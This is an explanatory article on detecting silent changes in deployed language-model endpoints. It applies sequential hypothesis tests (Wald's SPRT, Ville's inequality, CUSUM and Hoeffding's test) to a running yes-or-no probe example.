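# Detecting silent changes in a deployed language model with sequential tests when the reference distribution is unknown

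## What a silent model change is and what a monitor can see

A silent model change is an unannounced change in how a deployed language model answers. Most people who use such a model, for instance through ChatGPT or Claude, send text to an endpoint (an address at which a company serves the model) and get text back. The weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and the software that runs them stay on the company's machines, and the company can change either between requests. A monitor, meaning any outsider who wants to know whether this has happened, can examine only the model's answers.

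Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied how to detect from a stream of data that its source has changed. They usually assumed that the source's normal behaviour was known, as a manufacturer knows what its packets should weigh. Users of a language model have no such specification, because companies do not publish the probability with which a model gives each possible answer. The questions are therefore whether a monitor can detect a change while keeping the risk of a false alarm below a stated level, and what happens to that guarantee when nobody outside the company ever knew the model's original behaviour.

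### How an endpoint produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the answer it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the top-scoring tokens dominate. The serving software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two identical requests can therefore get different answers from a model that has not changed at all, and a monitor who simply compares today's answer with yesterday's will learn very little.

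All the theory uses one small example. A probe is a fixed prompt that a monitor sends repeatedly to compare the answers over time, and in this example it asks for a yes or a no. The model answers "yes" with probability 0.3 before the change and 0.5 after it, both at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature widens the gap. The original 0.3 would fall to about 0.155 at temperature 0.5, and to roughly 1 in 4,800 at 0.1. The probability after the change would stay at 0.5 at every temperature, because the two answers have equal scores. A monitor who can lower the temperature can therefore make some changes much easier to see. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) builds a detection method on prompts whose two leading tokens are nearly tied.

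That control is becoming rarer. According to Real Python, a programming tutorial site, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers, ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7 without raising an error, so a monitor using the gateway could wrongly believe that the probes run at temperature zero. In a compatibility table on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user notes that reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings.

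Along with text, some endpoints return log probabilities for a handful of the most likely tokens when the user asks for them, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains. A log probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token; for the "yes" in the example it is ln 0.3, or about −1.20. From text alone, a monitor needs 200 answers to estimate the 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.03, but it can calculate that probability from a single logprob, with some jitter added by the serving system.

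The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a fifty-token completion has more than 10^255 possible values, and a monitor will almost never see the same one twice. Monitors therefore either request very short answers or reduce long ones to a few features, and both methods limit what they can detect. A probe shows only how the model answers that probe. If a provider sent only programming questions to a cheaper model, the answers to a yes-or-no question on another subject would not change. But fine-tuning and quantization typically affect all of a model's weights, so the answers to a single arbitrary prompt can plausibly shift even when the change had nothing to do with that prompt.

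### What can change, and who is affected

The candidates fall into a few groups:

- The provider can alter the weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, pruning removes some of the weights, and quantization stores them at lower numerical precision so that the model runs more cheaply.
- It can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text.
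- It can update the inference software or move to other hardware. The arithmetic then comes out slightly differently, and sometimes the difference is large enough to tip the choice of token.
- It can change the routing, which decides the machine or model that handles a request. If a fifth of the traffic in the running example went to a model that says "yes" half the time, the overall rate would rise from 0.3 to only 0.34.
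- It can add or adjust layers around the model, such as safety filters, or a watermark that leaves a statistical trace in the text.

Providers' promises cover only part of the list. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed for the lifetime of that ID, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally with "minor differences in observable behavior". Some older Claude models also have aliases, short names that point to the most recent dated version, so the model behind an alias can change. OpenAI's *Changelog* records several kinds of change in 2026. In February the company made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster by changing its inference software but not the weights. In March it repaired the component that GPT-5.4 uses to read images, and on four dates between May and August it put a new version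 behind the name chat-latest. Intermediaries also make changes. Until 22 June 2026 OpenRouter ignored a reasoning-effort setting for recent Claude models. Since then it has passed the setting on, so the same request can now produce a different distribution of answers.

All of these were announced, at least to customers who read release pages, so strictly speaking they were not silent, but they show how many parts of a service can change while its name stays the same. Here, a silent change is any unannounced change in the output distribution, whatever its cause. Chauvin and colleagues take the same view in the logprob paper and do not try to distinguish between sources of change. A monitor who sees only answers would struggle to do so.

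Ordinary monitoring does little to detect silent changes. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that an endpoint can pass every check of uptime and speed while its answers drift, and that small shifts in format can break the software that reads the answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a survey of measurement failures in AI systems, lists silent provider updates among the failures that error-rate monitoring misses, and says detection usually takes from a day to several weeks.

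A silent model change can break a developer's application for no visible reason or make a researcher's experiment impossible to repeat. The most serious case is probably a regulator or customer who examined a model once, for safety or compliance, and still relies on the result, even though the model they examined may no longer be the one in use. In the spring of 2026, many users complained for weeks that Claude Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported. Anthropic denied that any changes it had made were meant to redirect computing power to other projects. Users' impressions are poor evidence in such a dispute. A test with a known false alarm rate would be better, provided someone had started it before the suspected change.

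### Is it the right model, and is it still the same one?

People who distrust an endpoint often confuse the question of whether it serves the model it advertises with the question of whether it has changed since they began watching. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats both as comparisons between two samples of outputs. A monitor can check the identity of an open-weight model by comparing the endpoint's outputs with those it generates from the developer's published weights, and can check for change by comparing them with the endpoint's earlier outputs.

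An identity check and a change detector can give different results. A provider that has served a quantized copy from the first day fails the identity check, although nothing has changed. If it then replaces the copy with the full-precision original, a change detector should raise an alarm, even though the endpoint now matches its label.

Identifying a model always requires outside information. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, assume a trusted endpoint that serves the named model faithfully, and they collect labelled answers from it before querying the suspect endpoint. *Forty Questions* (2026) also concerns identity, and uses one-word answers to work out which model is replying. What counts as a violation also depends on the purpose of the audit. Zhang and colleagues look for providers who profit by substituting a cheaper model, so they exclude changes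 in temperature or reasoning effort, which bring the provider no extra profit under per-token billing. A researcher trying to repeat an experiment would want to know about those changes.

In principle, a monitor can tell whether an endpoint has changed without any outside reference, by comparing its new answers with its earlier ones. For a closed model like GPT or Claude, this is often the only question an outsider can answer, because the developer does not release the weights. The rest of the theory is about this question.

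### The vocabulary of testing

P is the distribution of answers to a probe before any change (the reference distribution), and Q is the distribution afterwards. In the example, P gives "yes" probability 0.3 and Q gives it 0.5. If the change comes after T answers, the first T are drawn from P and all later ones from Q. The theory mostly assumes the draws are independent, which is only approximately true of real services.

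The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed and every answer comes from the same distribution. In the example, this means the chance of a "yes" is still 0.3. The alternative hypothesis is that a change has occurred and the chance is now 0.5. A test makes a type I error, or false alarm, if it reports a change that did not happen, and a type II error, or miss, if it fails to report one that did. Suppose the monitor sends the probe 100 times and reports a change if it gets 40 or more "yes" answers. If the chance of a "yes" is still 0.3, the monitor raises a false alarm about 2 percent of the time. If the chance is now 0.5, it misses the change about 2 percent of the time, so the test's power, its chance of catching a real change, is about 98 percent. The false-alarm rate that a monitor will tolerate is usually called alpha.

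How hard P and Q are to tell apart depends on how much each answer reveals. A "yes" is more likely after the change, and statisticians score it as ln(0.5/0.3), or +0.511. A "no" scores ln(0.5/0.7), or −0.336. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(Q||P) is the average score per answer when the answers really come from Q:

D(Q||P) = 0.5 × 0.511 − 0.5 × 0.336 = 0.0872

The divergence is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. In the example, D(P||Q), the average evidence against Q when the answers come from P, is 0.0823. Both divergences are small, so a single answer to this probe provides very little evidence and a monitor has to accumulate many answers.

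An error exponent measures how fast an error probability falls as answers accumulate. If the probability shrinks roughly like exp(−rn), where n is the number of answers, then r is the exponent. With r = 0.0823, every 28 additional answers would cut the probability about tenfold.

The 100-answer test is run once, but a monitor of a live endpoint keeps testing. Running a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate every day for a year would produce about 18 false alarms on average, even if the endpoint never changed. Sequential tests account for repeated checks in their false-alarm guarantees. They rely on a stopping time, which is a rule for when to stop that uses only the data seen so far. Stopping at the fifth "yes" in a row is a stopping time, but stopping one answer before the longest run of "yes" begins is not, because applying that rule requires knowing later answers.

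### Four states of knowledge

How much a sequential test can promise depends on what the monitor knew at the outset. Four situations, in order of decreasing knowledge, organise the mathematics:

1. The monitor knows both P and Q, and asks only whether the chance of a "yes" is 0.3 or 0.5. An engineer who holds the old and the new version of a model is in this position, and so, nearly, is an auditor who suspects one particular quantized copy of an open-weight model.

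2. The monitor knows P but not Q. Someone who runs the published weights of an open model can work out that the rate should be 0.3, yet has no idea what might replace it. The rate could move to 0.5, to 0.1 or to 0.31, and the test has to watch for all of them at once.

3. The monitor has a baseline sample, a batch of answers collected before or early in monitoring, and estimates P from it. If 60 of 200 baseline answers were "yes", the estimate is 0.3, but the true rate could easily lie anywhere from 0.24 to 0.36. Most practical tools start here. Chauvin and colleagues, in the paper on token-efficient detection, separate an initialization stage from a later detection stage, and the system that Leshin and colleagues describe opens with a baseline of 800 short requests. The danger is that a test may take an unlucky baseline for a change in the model.

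4. The monitor knows nothing except the stream itself. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, set the problem up in this form. Their null hypothesis is that all the answers come from some single distribution, which may be any member of a broad class, and the bound on false alarms has to hold for every member. Older methods ask the user to say in advance which distributions count as "before" and which as "after". Here any distribution can play either part, and a rate of 0.5 is no more suspicious in itself than a rate of 0.3. Evidence of a change can come only from a contrast between earlier and later answers in the same stream. If the model changed just before the first probe, every answer comes from Q, and the stream looks exactly like that of an endpoint that has always said "yes" half the time.

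## Wald's test, when the distributions before and after the change are both known

Suppose the chance of a "yes" is known to be 0.3 before a change and 0.5 after it. By the normal approximation, a fixed-size test like the 100-answer count above needs about 124 answers to keep both error probabilities near 1 percent. It reports a change if 50 or more of them are "yes". A test with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, run hourly, or 8,760 times a year, gives about 88 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changes. The chance of at least one is 21 percent on the first day and more than 80 percent by the end of the first week.

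If the monitor keeps adding new answers to the old ones and tests the growing total against the same 1 percent cut-off at every look, random fluctuation will eventually cause a false alarm. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces complaints about this practice back to 1940, when Feller noticed it in studies of extrasensory perception. Anscombe later called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Still, in an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56 percent admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. *Sequential Analysis* (Lai, 2001) describes the same problem in clinical trials, where Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how far repeated looks push the overall error rate above the nominal one.

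A monitor could instead divide the 1 percent false-alarm risk among the year's tests, running each at a false-alarm rate of about one in a million. This keeps the total risk below 1 percent, but only for that year, and each hourly batch would have to grow from 124 answers to roughly 280 to keep the same miss rate.

### A running score with two thresholds

Abraham Wald developed a better method in 1943, in response to wartime demand for more efficient tests of anti-aircraft gunnery, and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). With his sequential probability ratio test, the monitor weighs the evidence after every answer and stops as soon as it is strong enough in either direction. The evidence is the running sum of the scores for single answers, the same scores whose average gives the divergence:

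S_n = Σ ln( Q(x_i) / P(x_i) )

where x_i is the i-th answer and the sum runs over the first n. In the example, the score starts at zero, rises by 0.511 with every "yes" and falls by 0.336 with every "no". If the first four answers are yes, no, yes, yes, it goes to 0.511, 0.174, 0.685 and 1.196. Undoing the logarithm gives the likelihood ratio, L_n = exp(S_n), which after those four answers is 3.3. The answers are 3.3 times as probable if the model has changed as they are if it has not.

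The monitor fixes two thresholds before starting. For a false-alarm level α and a miss level β, safe choices are ln(1/α) above zero and −ln(1/β) below it. With both errors at 1 percent these are +4.605 and −4.605, or likelihood ratios of 100 and 1/100. After each answer the monitor does one of three things:

- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, stop and report a change.
- If it is at or below the lower threshold, stop and report no change.
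- Otherwise, send the probe again.

The quickest possible report of a change takes ten "yes" answers in a row, and the quickest possible all-clear takes fourteen "no" answers.

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives a short proof that these thresholds achieve the promised error levels. By the definition of the upper threshold, every sequence of answers that ends with the score at or above it is at least 100 times as probable under Q as under P. The total probability of these sequences is at most 1 under Q, so their total probability under P, which is the false-alarm probability, is at most 1/100. Exchanging P and Q gives the bound on misses.

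The real error rates are somewhat lower than the bounds, because the score moves in jumps and usually lands a little past the threshold. Statisticians call this overshoot. In the example, a single "yes" multiplies the likelihood ratio by 5/3, so at an alarm the ratio lies between 100 and about 167. By a bound given as an exercise in the MIT notes, the true false-alarm probability is at least 0.59 percent. The test is therefore slightly stricter than the 1 percent target requires, and it uses some extra samples as a result.

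### The likelihood ratio as a fair bet

A second derivation of the false-alarm bound shows why it survives any amount of looking at the data. It rests on one small calculation. If nothing has changed, the next answer multiplies the likelihood ratio by 5/3 with probability 0.3 and by 5/7 with probability 0.7, and the average of the two factors is

0.3 × 5/3 + 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

So the ratio's expected value after the next answer equals its current value. The ratio also starts at 1 and is never negative, which makes it a test martingale. Ramdas and colleagues interpret such a process as the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against P at the odds P implies, reinvesting everything each time. If P is right, the odds are fair and no betting strategy can make money on average.

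A gambler at fair odds is unlikely to become rich. Jean Ville put this in exact form in 1939: if M is a test martingale, then

P( M ever reaches 1/α ) ≤ α

To prove Ville's inequality, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α or after n bets, whichever comes first. The bets are fair, so the expected final sum is 1. The final sum is at least 1/α if the gambler reaches the target and at least zero otherwise. The probability of reaching the target within n bets therefore cannot exceed α, since otherwise the expected sum would be more than 1. This holds for every n, so it also holds for an unlimited series of bets.

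Because the bound limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, it still holds if the operator checks after each answer, pauses for a week or continues longer than planned. The hourly fixed-size test lacks this protection because its 1 percent false alarm rate applies to each check separately.

Ville's inequality does not depend on a lower threshold, so the monitor can drop it. The resulting one-sided test reports a change when the score reaches 4.605 and otherwise continues indefinitely. If the model never changes, the test has at most a 1 percent chance of ever stopping. If the answers come from Q, the score drifts upwards and the test is certain to stop, which makes it a power-one test. Ramdas and colleagues distinguish it from Wald's original test, in which the monitor can also accept the null hypothesis and has to fix the stopping rule beforehand.

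Of all the fair bets against P, the likelihood ratio makes the logarithm of the gambler's money grow fastest on average if the answers come from Q. The average growth per answer is D(Q||P), here 0.0872 nats. This divergence is therefore the maximum average rate at which anyone can accumulate this kind of evidence against P, and it appears in every formula for how long detection takes.

### How many answers the test needs

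Wald's test has no fixed sample size, but an identity that Wald proved gives its average. If N is the number of answers at which the monitor stops, then

E[S_N] = E[N] × E[score of one answer]

This is obvious for a fixed N. It remains true for a random N because the monitor uses only the earlier answers to decide whether to send the next probe, and that decision cannot affect what the next answer will be. Each answer the monitor collects therefore has the usual average score. The identity can fail for a stopping rule that uses later answers. The MIT notes also show that the chance of needing more than n answers shrinks geometrically with n, so the average number of answers is finite.

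After a change, the score ends near +4.605 in about 99 percent of cases and near −4.605 in the rest, which averages to 4.513. Each answer contributes 0.0872 on average, so the test takes an average of about 4.513 / 0.0872, or 52 answers. Without a change, the signs reverse and each answer contributes −0.0823 on average, which gives about 55 answers. Overshoot lengthens both tests slightly, but it cannot exceed one step, so the averages are at most about 59 and 60 answers.

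The fixed-size test needed 124 answers. Wald's test reaches the same error levels with fewer than half as many on average, whichever hypothesis is true. A run may need more than 124 if the answers happen to be ambiguous.

### Error exponents

The advantage of Wald's test over a fixed-size test grows as the required error rates get smaller. A fixed-size test collects n answers and reports a change when the share of "yes" exceeds some cut-off between 0.3 and 0.5. Raising the cut-off makes false alarms rarer and misses more common. With the cut-off at 0.5, the false-alarm exponent reaches its maximum, D(Q||P) = 0.0872, but the test misses about half of all changes however many answers it collects. With the cut-off at 0.3, the miss exponent is D(P||Q) = 0.0823, but about half of all tests on an unchanged model end in a false alarm. A cut-off of about 0.397 makes the two exponents equal, but both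 are then only 0.0213, a value called the Chernoff exponent.

With Wald's test, the monitor does not have to choose between few false alarms and few misses. *Reliability of Sequential Hypothesis Testing Can Be Achieved by an Almost-Fixed-Length Test* (Lalitha and Javidi, 2016) restates the classical result that, among tests that average at most n answers under either hypothesis, a sequential test attains the exponents D(Q||P) for false alarms and D(P||Q) for misses at the same time. After a change the score climbs by 0.0872 per answer, so a monitor who can collect n answers on average can set the upper threshold near 0.0872n, which makes the false-alarm bound exp(−0.0872n). Without a change the score falls by 0.0823 per answer, so the lower threshold can be near −0.0823n. Both exponents are about four times the Chernoff exponent, so for very small errors the sequential test needs, on average,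 about a quarter as many answers as a fixed-length test.

Lalitha and Javidi show that a test can achieve this without constant recalculation or highly variable sample sizes. Their test collects n answers and decides immediately if the average score is clearly high or clearly low. Otherwise, it collects a larger second batch and decides on the new answers alone. The chance of needing the second batch falls exponentially with n, yet the test's error exponents can be made arbitrarily close to Wald's. By their formula, the second batch in the running example would need to be a little over four times the size of the first. At least in the limit of small errors, almost all of the benefit of sequential testing seems to come from being able to continue in the rare cases where the first batch is ambiguous.

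### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

Among tests whose two error probabilities are no larger than its own, Wald's test needs the fewest answers on average, both when P is true and when Q is true. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved this in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, and the MIT notes call the result "unexpectedly strong". It means that a monitor can't reach a verdict sooner on average after a change by accepting a longer wait when nothing has changed, unless it also accepts a higher probability of error.

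Wald's test is optimal if an endpoint's answers are independent draws from one distribution, that distribution is exactly P or exactly Q, and the competing tests have finite average sample sizes. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, report that the first condition can be relaxed. The test stays close to optimal for dependent data when the error probabilities are small, provided that the average score settles quickly enough on a fixed value.

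The second condition is harder to drop. Lai points out that when the truth lies between the two hypotheses, Wald's test can take considerably longer than a fixed-size test. In the running example, if the chance of a "yes" moved to 0.397, the score would not drift in either direction and would reach a threshold only by chance. That takes at least 123 answers on average, about as many as the fixed-size test. With both error rates at 0.1 percent, it takes at least 277 on average, while the fixed-size test needs about 219.

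### From one decision to endless watching

Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, but a monitor who has just concluded that a model is unchanged still has to watch it tomorrow. The one-sided test can run forever with a total false-alarm risk of 1 percent, but it is slow to detect a change that follows a long quiet period. Before the change, its score falls by 0.0823 per answer, so after 1,000 answers it stands near −82. If the model then changes, the score has to make up that loss before it can reach the threshold, which takes almost another 1,000 answers, or about six weeks with hourly probes.

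E. S. Page proposed the remedy in 1954, for quality control in factories. His cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, does not let the score fall below zero:

W_n = max( 0, W_(n−1) + ln( Q(x_n) / P(x_n) ) ), with W_0 = 0

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. The theory is easier if we treat CUSUM as an equivalent set of one-sided Wald tests, with a new test starting at every answer and all of them running in parallel. W_n is the highest score among these tests, or zero if all the scores are negative, and CUSUM raises an alarm as soon as any score reaches h. One of the tests starts exactly when the change occurs, so answers from before the change haven't lowered its score.

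Because CUSUM starts a new test at every answer, it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually if nothing ever changes, so the probability of ever raising one can't be kept below a limit such as 1 percent. Page instead measured false alarms by the average run length, the expected number of answers before a false alarm when nothing changes. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed that if a one-sided test has a probability of at most α of ever stopping when nothing changes, then starting a copy at every answer and raising an alarm as soon as any copy stops gives an average run length of at least 1/α.

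Suppose the monitor restarts after each false alarm and runs indefinitely. Each alarm comes from a copy that started after the previous alarm, so no two alarms come from the same copy. In the long run, at most a fraction α of copies ever stop. There is one copy per answer, so there are at most α alarms per answer on average, and the average gap between alarms is at least 1/α answers.

By Ville's inequality, a single copy with threshold h has α = exp(−h). To guarantee an average run length of A, the monitor therefore sets h = ln A. After a change the score climbs at D(Q||P) per answer and has to cover a distance of ln A, so the detection delay is about

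ln A / D(Q||P)

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in the same way: a false-alarm budget of A requires ln A nats of evidence, and each answer after the change supplies D(Q||P) nats on average. The paper uses CUSUM to detect when a language model starts to hallucinate, with 33 measurements per token. It estimates that each token carries about 3.5 nats, forty times as much as the yes-or-no probe, and that the shortest possible delay is little more than one token.

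The probe is much slower. For hourly probes and several target run lengths, the formula gives:

| Target average run length A | In time | Threshold ln A | Delay in answers | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 6.9 | 79 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 14 months | 9.2 | 106 | 4.4 |
| 100,000 | 11 years | 11.5 | 132 | 5.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | 13.8 | 158 | 6.6 |

The guaranteed average time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it, as the review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes in general form. Making that time ten times longer adds about 26 answers to the delay. A monitor who sends one probe an hour can have an average of 11 years between false alarms and still detect the change in five or six days. The hourly fixed-size test used 124 times as many answers and gave 88 false alarms a year.

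Run lengths vary widely around the 11-year average, roughly like waiting times for a rare random event. If the average were exactly 100,000 hours, there would still be about an 8 percent chance of a false alarm in the first year. A regulator who wants to act on an alarm should probably ask for this first-year probability as well as the average.

Lorden also proved that CUSUM is nearly optimal. He measured a detector's delay in the worst case, over both the moment of the change and the answers before it. When A is large, no detector with an average run length of at least A can have a worst-case delay much below ln A / D(Q||P). In 1986, Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any A, provided its threshold makes the average run length exactly A. No detector with at least that average run length has a shorter worst-case delay. Finding that threshold usually takes simulation, but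 h = ln A is a safe substitute.

A detector can reasonably be judged by more than its worst-case delay. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared CUSUM with the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points of the change instead of taking the largest, as CUSUM does. They simulated a shift of half a standard deviation in the mean of normally distributed data and set every detector to an average run length of 1,000. CUSUM had the smallest maximum delay, which occurred when the change came at the start, but Shiryaev-Roberts detected later changes faster. For both procedures, the worst-case delay rose linearly with the logarithm of the run length, with the slope that Lorden's formula predicts.

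### Where the calculations use P and Q

A user of a commercial endpoint normally knows neither distribution, so it matters which parts of the theory depend on P and which on Q. The score of a single answer x is the logarithm of Q(x)/P(x), so it depends on both. The guarantees are easier to separate by which distribution they depend on.

Q determines how quickly the test detects a change and how often it misses one. The lower threshold limits misses because P/Q is a fair bet when the answers come from Q, and the 52 answers for Wald's test and 132 for CUSUM both come from dividing by D(Q||P). A wrong guess at Q can make detection much slower or unlikely. Suppose the rate moves to 0.4 but the monitor scores the answers for a move to 0.5. The score then rises by only 0.0024 per answer, and the one-sided test takes about 1,900 answers to reach its threshold, compared with about 200 for a test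 designed for 0.4. If the rate drops to 0.1, the score falls, and the one-sided test will probably never report the change.

The protection against false alarms depends only on P. In the calculation 0.3 × 5/3 + 0.7 × 5/7 = 1, the probabilities of P cancel against the denominators, and the result would be 1 for any other choice of Q. Ville's inequality and Lorden's bound on the average run length therefore hold even if Q is a completely wrong description of the change, but not if P is wrong. If the unchanged model says "yes" 36 percent of the time instead of 30, the average factor is 1.057, so the bet is no longer fair, and the one-sided test's chance of a false alarm is between 15 and 18 percent instead of at most 1 percent.

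Li and Wang (2024) point out in *A Unified Study on Sequentiality in Universal Classification with Empirically Observed Statistics* that the optimal stopping rule "critically relies on the knowledge of the underlying distributions". Knowledge of Q is easier to do without than knowledge of P. A monitor who knows only P can substitute any distribution for Q and keep the false-alarm bound. The monitor then needs a way to choose a substitute that still detects changes quickly, or can instead use a measure of distance from P that requires no alternative distribution, as in Hoeffding's test.

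## Hoeffding's test and its sequential relatives, when only the reference is known

Wassily Hoeffding's 1965 paper *Asymptotically Optimal Tests for Multinomial Distributions* presents a test for a monitor who knows P but not Q. The test depends only on how far the distribution of observed answers is from P.

The monitor collects n answers and computes their empirical distribution p̂, which is simply the share of each possible answer in the sample. The test reports a change if

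D(p̂||P) > η

where η is a threshold fixed in advance. With η = 0.02, the monitor in the example reports a change if the share of "yes" is below 0.211 or above 0.394.

Hoeffding's test is a likelihood-ratio test with Q estimated from the data. The estimate is the empirical distribution of the answers, p̂, because it is the distribution under which those answers are most probable. *Universal and Composite Hypothesis Testing via Mismatched Divergence* (Unnikrishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2009) shows that substituting p̂ for Q makes the average score per answer exactly D(p̂||P).

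### Sanov's theorem and the two exponents

Both error exponents follow from a theorem about how often a sample looks unlike its source. Suppose that the answers come from a distribution R and that there are k possible answers, or symbols. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2014), in *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop*, list the ingredients:

- A particular sequence of n answers with shares V has probability exp(−n[D(V||R) + H(V)]), where H(V) is the entropy of V.
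- At most exp(nH(V)) sequences have those shares, so the probability of seeing the shares V at all is at most exp(−nD(V||R)).
- There are at most (n+1)^k possible sets of shares, a number that grows much more slowly than any exponential.

The probability that the shares fall in some region therefore depends, to a first approximation, on the single most likely point in that region:

Pr(p̂ in region) ≈ exp(−n × smallest D(V||R) in the region)

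Sanov's theorem gives the exponent for each error as the smallest divergence, among the shares that cause the error, from the distribution that generated the answers. A false alarm occurs when the answers come from P but their shares have a divergence from P above η. The smallest divergence in that region is η, here 0.02, so that is the false-alarm exponent. A miss occurs when the answers come from Q but the share of "yes" answers is between 0.211 and 0.394. The point in that range nearest to Q's 0.5 is 0.394, so the miss exponent is D(0.394||0.5) = 0.0227, where each distribution is written as its chance of a "yes".

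Hoeffding's test does not use Q, but for each Q it has the same miss exponent as a likelihood-ratio test designed for that Q with the same false-alarm exponent. A likelihood-ratio test designed for a move to 0.5 would also put its cut-off at 0.394. If the rate had dropped to 0.1 instead, Hoeffding's lower cut-off would give a miss exponent of 0.054, as would a test designed for 0.1.

Any test with a false-alarm exponent of at least η must treat shares V as "no change" if their divergence from P is less than η, because an unchanged model produces those shares with a probability of about exp(−nD(V||P)), which is more than the test's whole allowance for false alarms. This covers practically everything that Hoeffding's test accepts, so the other test must miss changes at least as often as Hoeffding's, to the accuracy of the exponents, whatever Q is. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2021), in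 *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing*, reach the same conclusion by calculation. For both tests, the most likely way to miss a change is to see shares proportional to P^(1−λ) × Q^λ for some λ between 0 and 1, and a suitable pair of thresholds gives both tests the same λ.

Exponents give only rough estimates of error rates. With 230 answers, the estimates are 1 percent for false alarms and about 0.5 percent for misses, but the true probabilities for this probe are about 0.25 and 0.06 percent.

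### What the exponents hide

Hoeffding's test cannot reliably detect a change whose divergence from P is below the threshold. If the rate moved from 0.3 to 0.35, the divergence would be only 0.0058. As answers accumulated, the share of "yes" would settle near 0.35, well inside the accepted range, and the test would become increasingly likely to miss the change. A low enough threshold would make this change detectable, but at any positive threshold some changes are too small to detect.

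A second cost depends on the number of symbols. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2022), in *Universal Neyman-Pearson Classification with a Known Hypothesis*, give the false-alarm probability more exactly. For Hoeffding's test it is proportional to

n^((k−3)/2) × exp(−nη)

and for the likelihood-ratio test to n^(−1/2) × exp(−nη). With two symbols the powers of n are equal. With 20 symbols, Hoeffding's test has a factor of n^8.5. An exponential eventually overwhelms any power of n, so the exponent stays the same, but "eventually" can be a long way off.

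Unnikrishnan and colleagues explain that the factor arises because random variation alone makes p̂ differ from P, and each additional symbol adds another way for it to differ. If the model hasn't changed, the mean and variance of n × D(p̂||P) both approach (k−1)/2, and its distribution approaches that of half a chi-square variable with k−1 degrees of freedom. In their simulations with 20 equally likely symbols, this approximation predicted the false-alarm rate far better than Sanov's theorem did. For 20 symbols, 1,000 answers and a threshold of 0.02, the estimate from Sanov's theorem is a false-alarm probability of about 2 in a billion, while the chi-square approximation gives about 0.3 percent, more than a million times as high. The threshold for a monitor with more than a few symbols should therefore be set from the chi-square distribution or by simulation.

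An auditor who has some answers from the suspected replacement can do better, though a monitor waiting for an unknown change has none. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2022) use a sample of such answers to flatten the boundary of Hoeffding's region on the side facing Q, which restores the factor n^(−1/2) for any number of symbols. The sample may have to be large. For a change from 0.3 to 0.4 and a false-alarm exponent of 0.005, their bound guarantees the full miss exponent once the sample has about 14 answers for every answer under test.

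### A fair bet without knowing Q

Hoeffding's test is a fixed-size test, and repeating it every hour produces false alarms just as repeating any other fixed-size test does. Nor can the monitor simply treat exp(n × D(p̂||P)) as a running likelihood ratio and apply Ville's inequality. After one answer this quantity is 1/0.3 if the answer was "yes" and 1/0.7 if it was "no", so its expected value on an unchanged model is

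0.3 × 1/0.3 + 0.7 × 1/0.7 = 2

A fair bet would have an expected value of 1. The gambler in this case gets to see each answer before choosing the odds.

The remedy is to estimate Q from earlier answers only. Before each new answer, the monitor guesses the chance of a "yes", for instance as (number of "yes" so far + 1) / (number of answers so far + 2). The monitor then multiplies the running score by guess/0.3 if the answer is "yes", or by (1 − guess)/0.7 if it is "no". For the sequence yes, no, yes, yes, the guesses are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5. The score goes from 1 to 1.67, 0.79, 1.32 and 2.65, compared with a final score of 3.3 for a monitor who knew that Q was 0.5. Whatever the guess, the expected factor on an unchanged model is 1, by the same cancellation as before. The score is therefore a test martingale, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α on an unchanged model is at most α.

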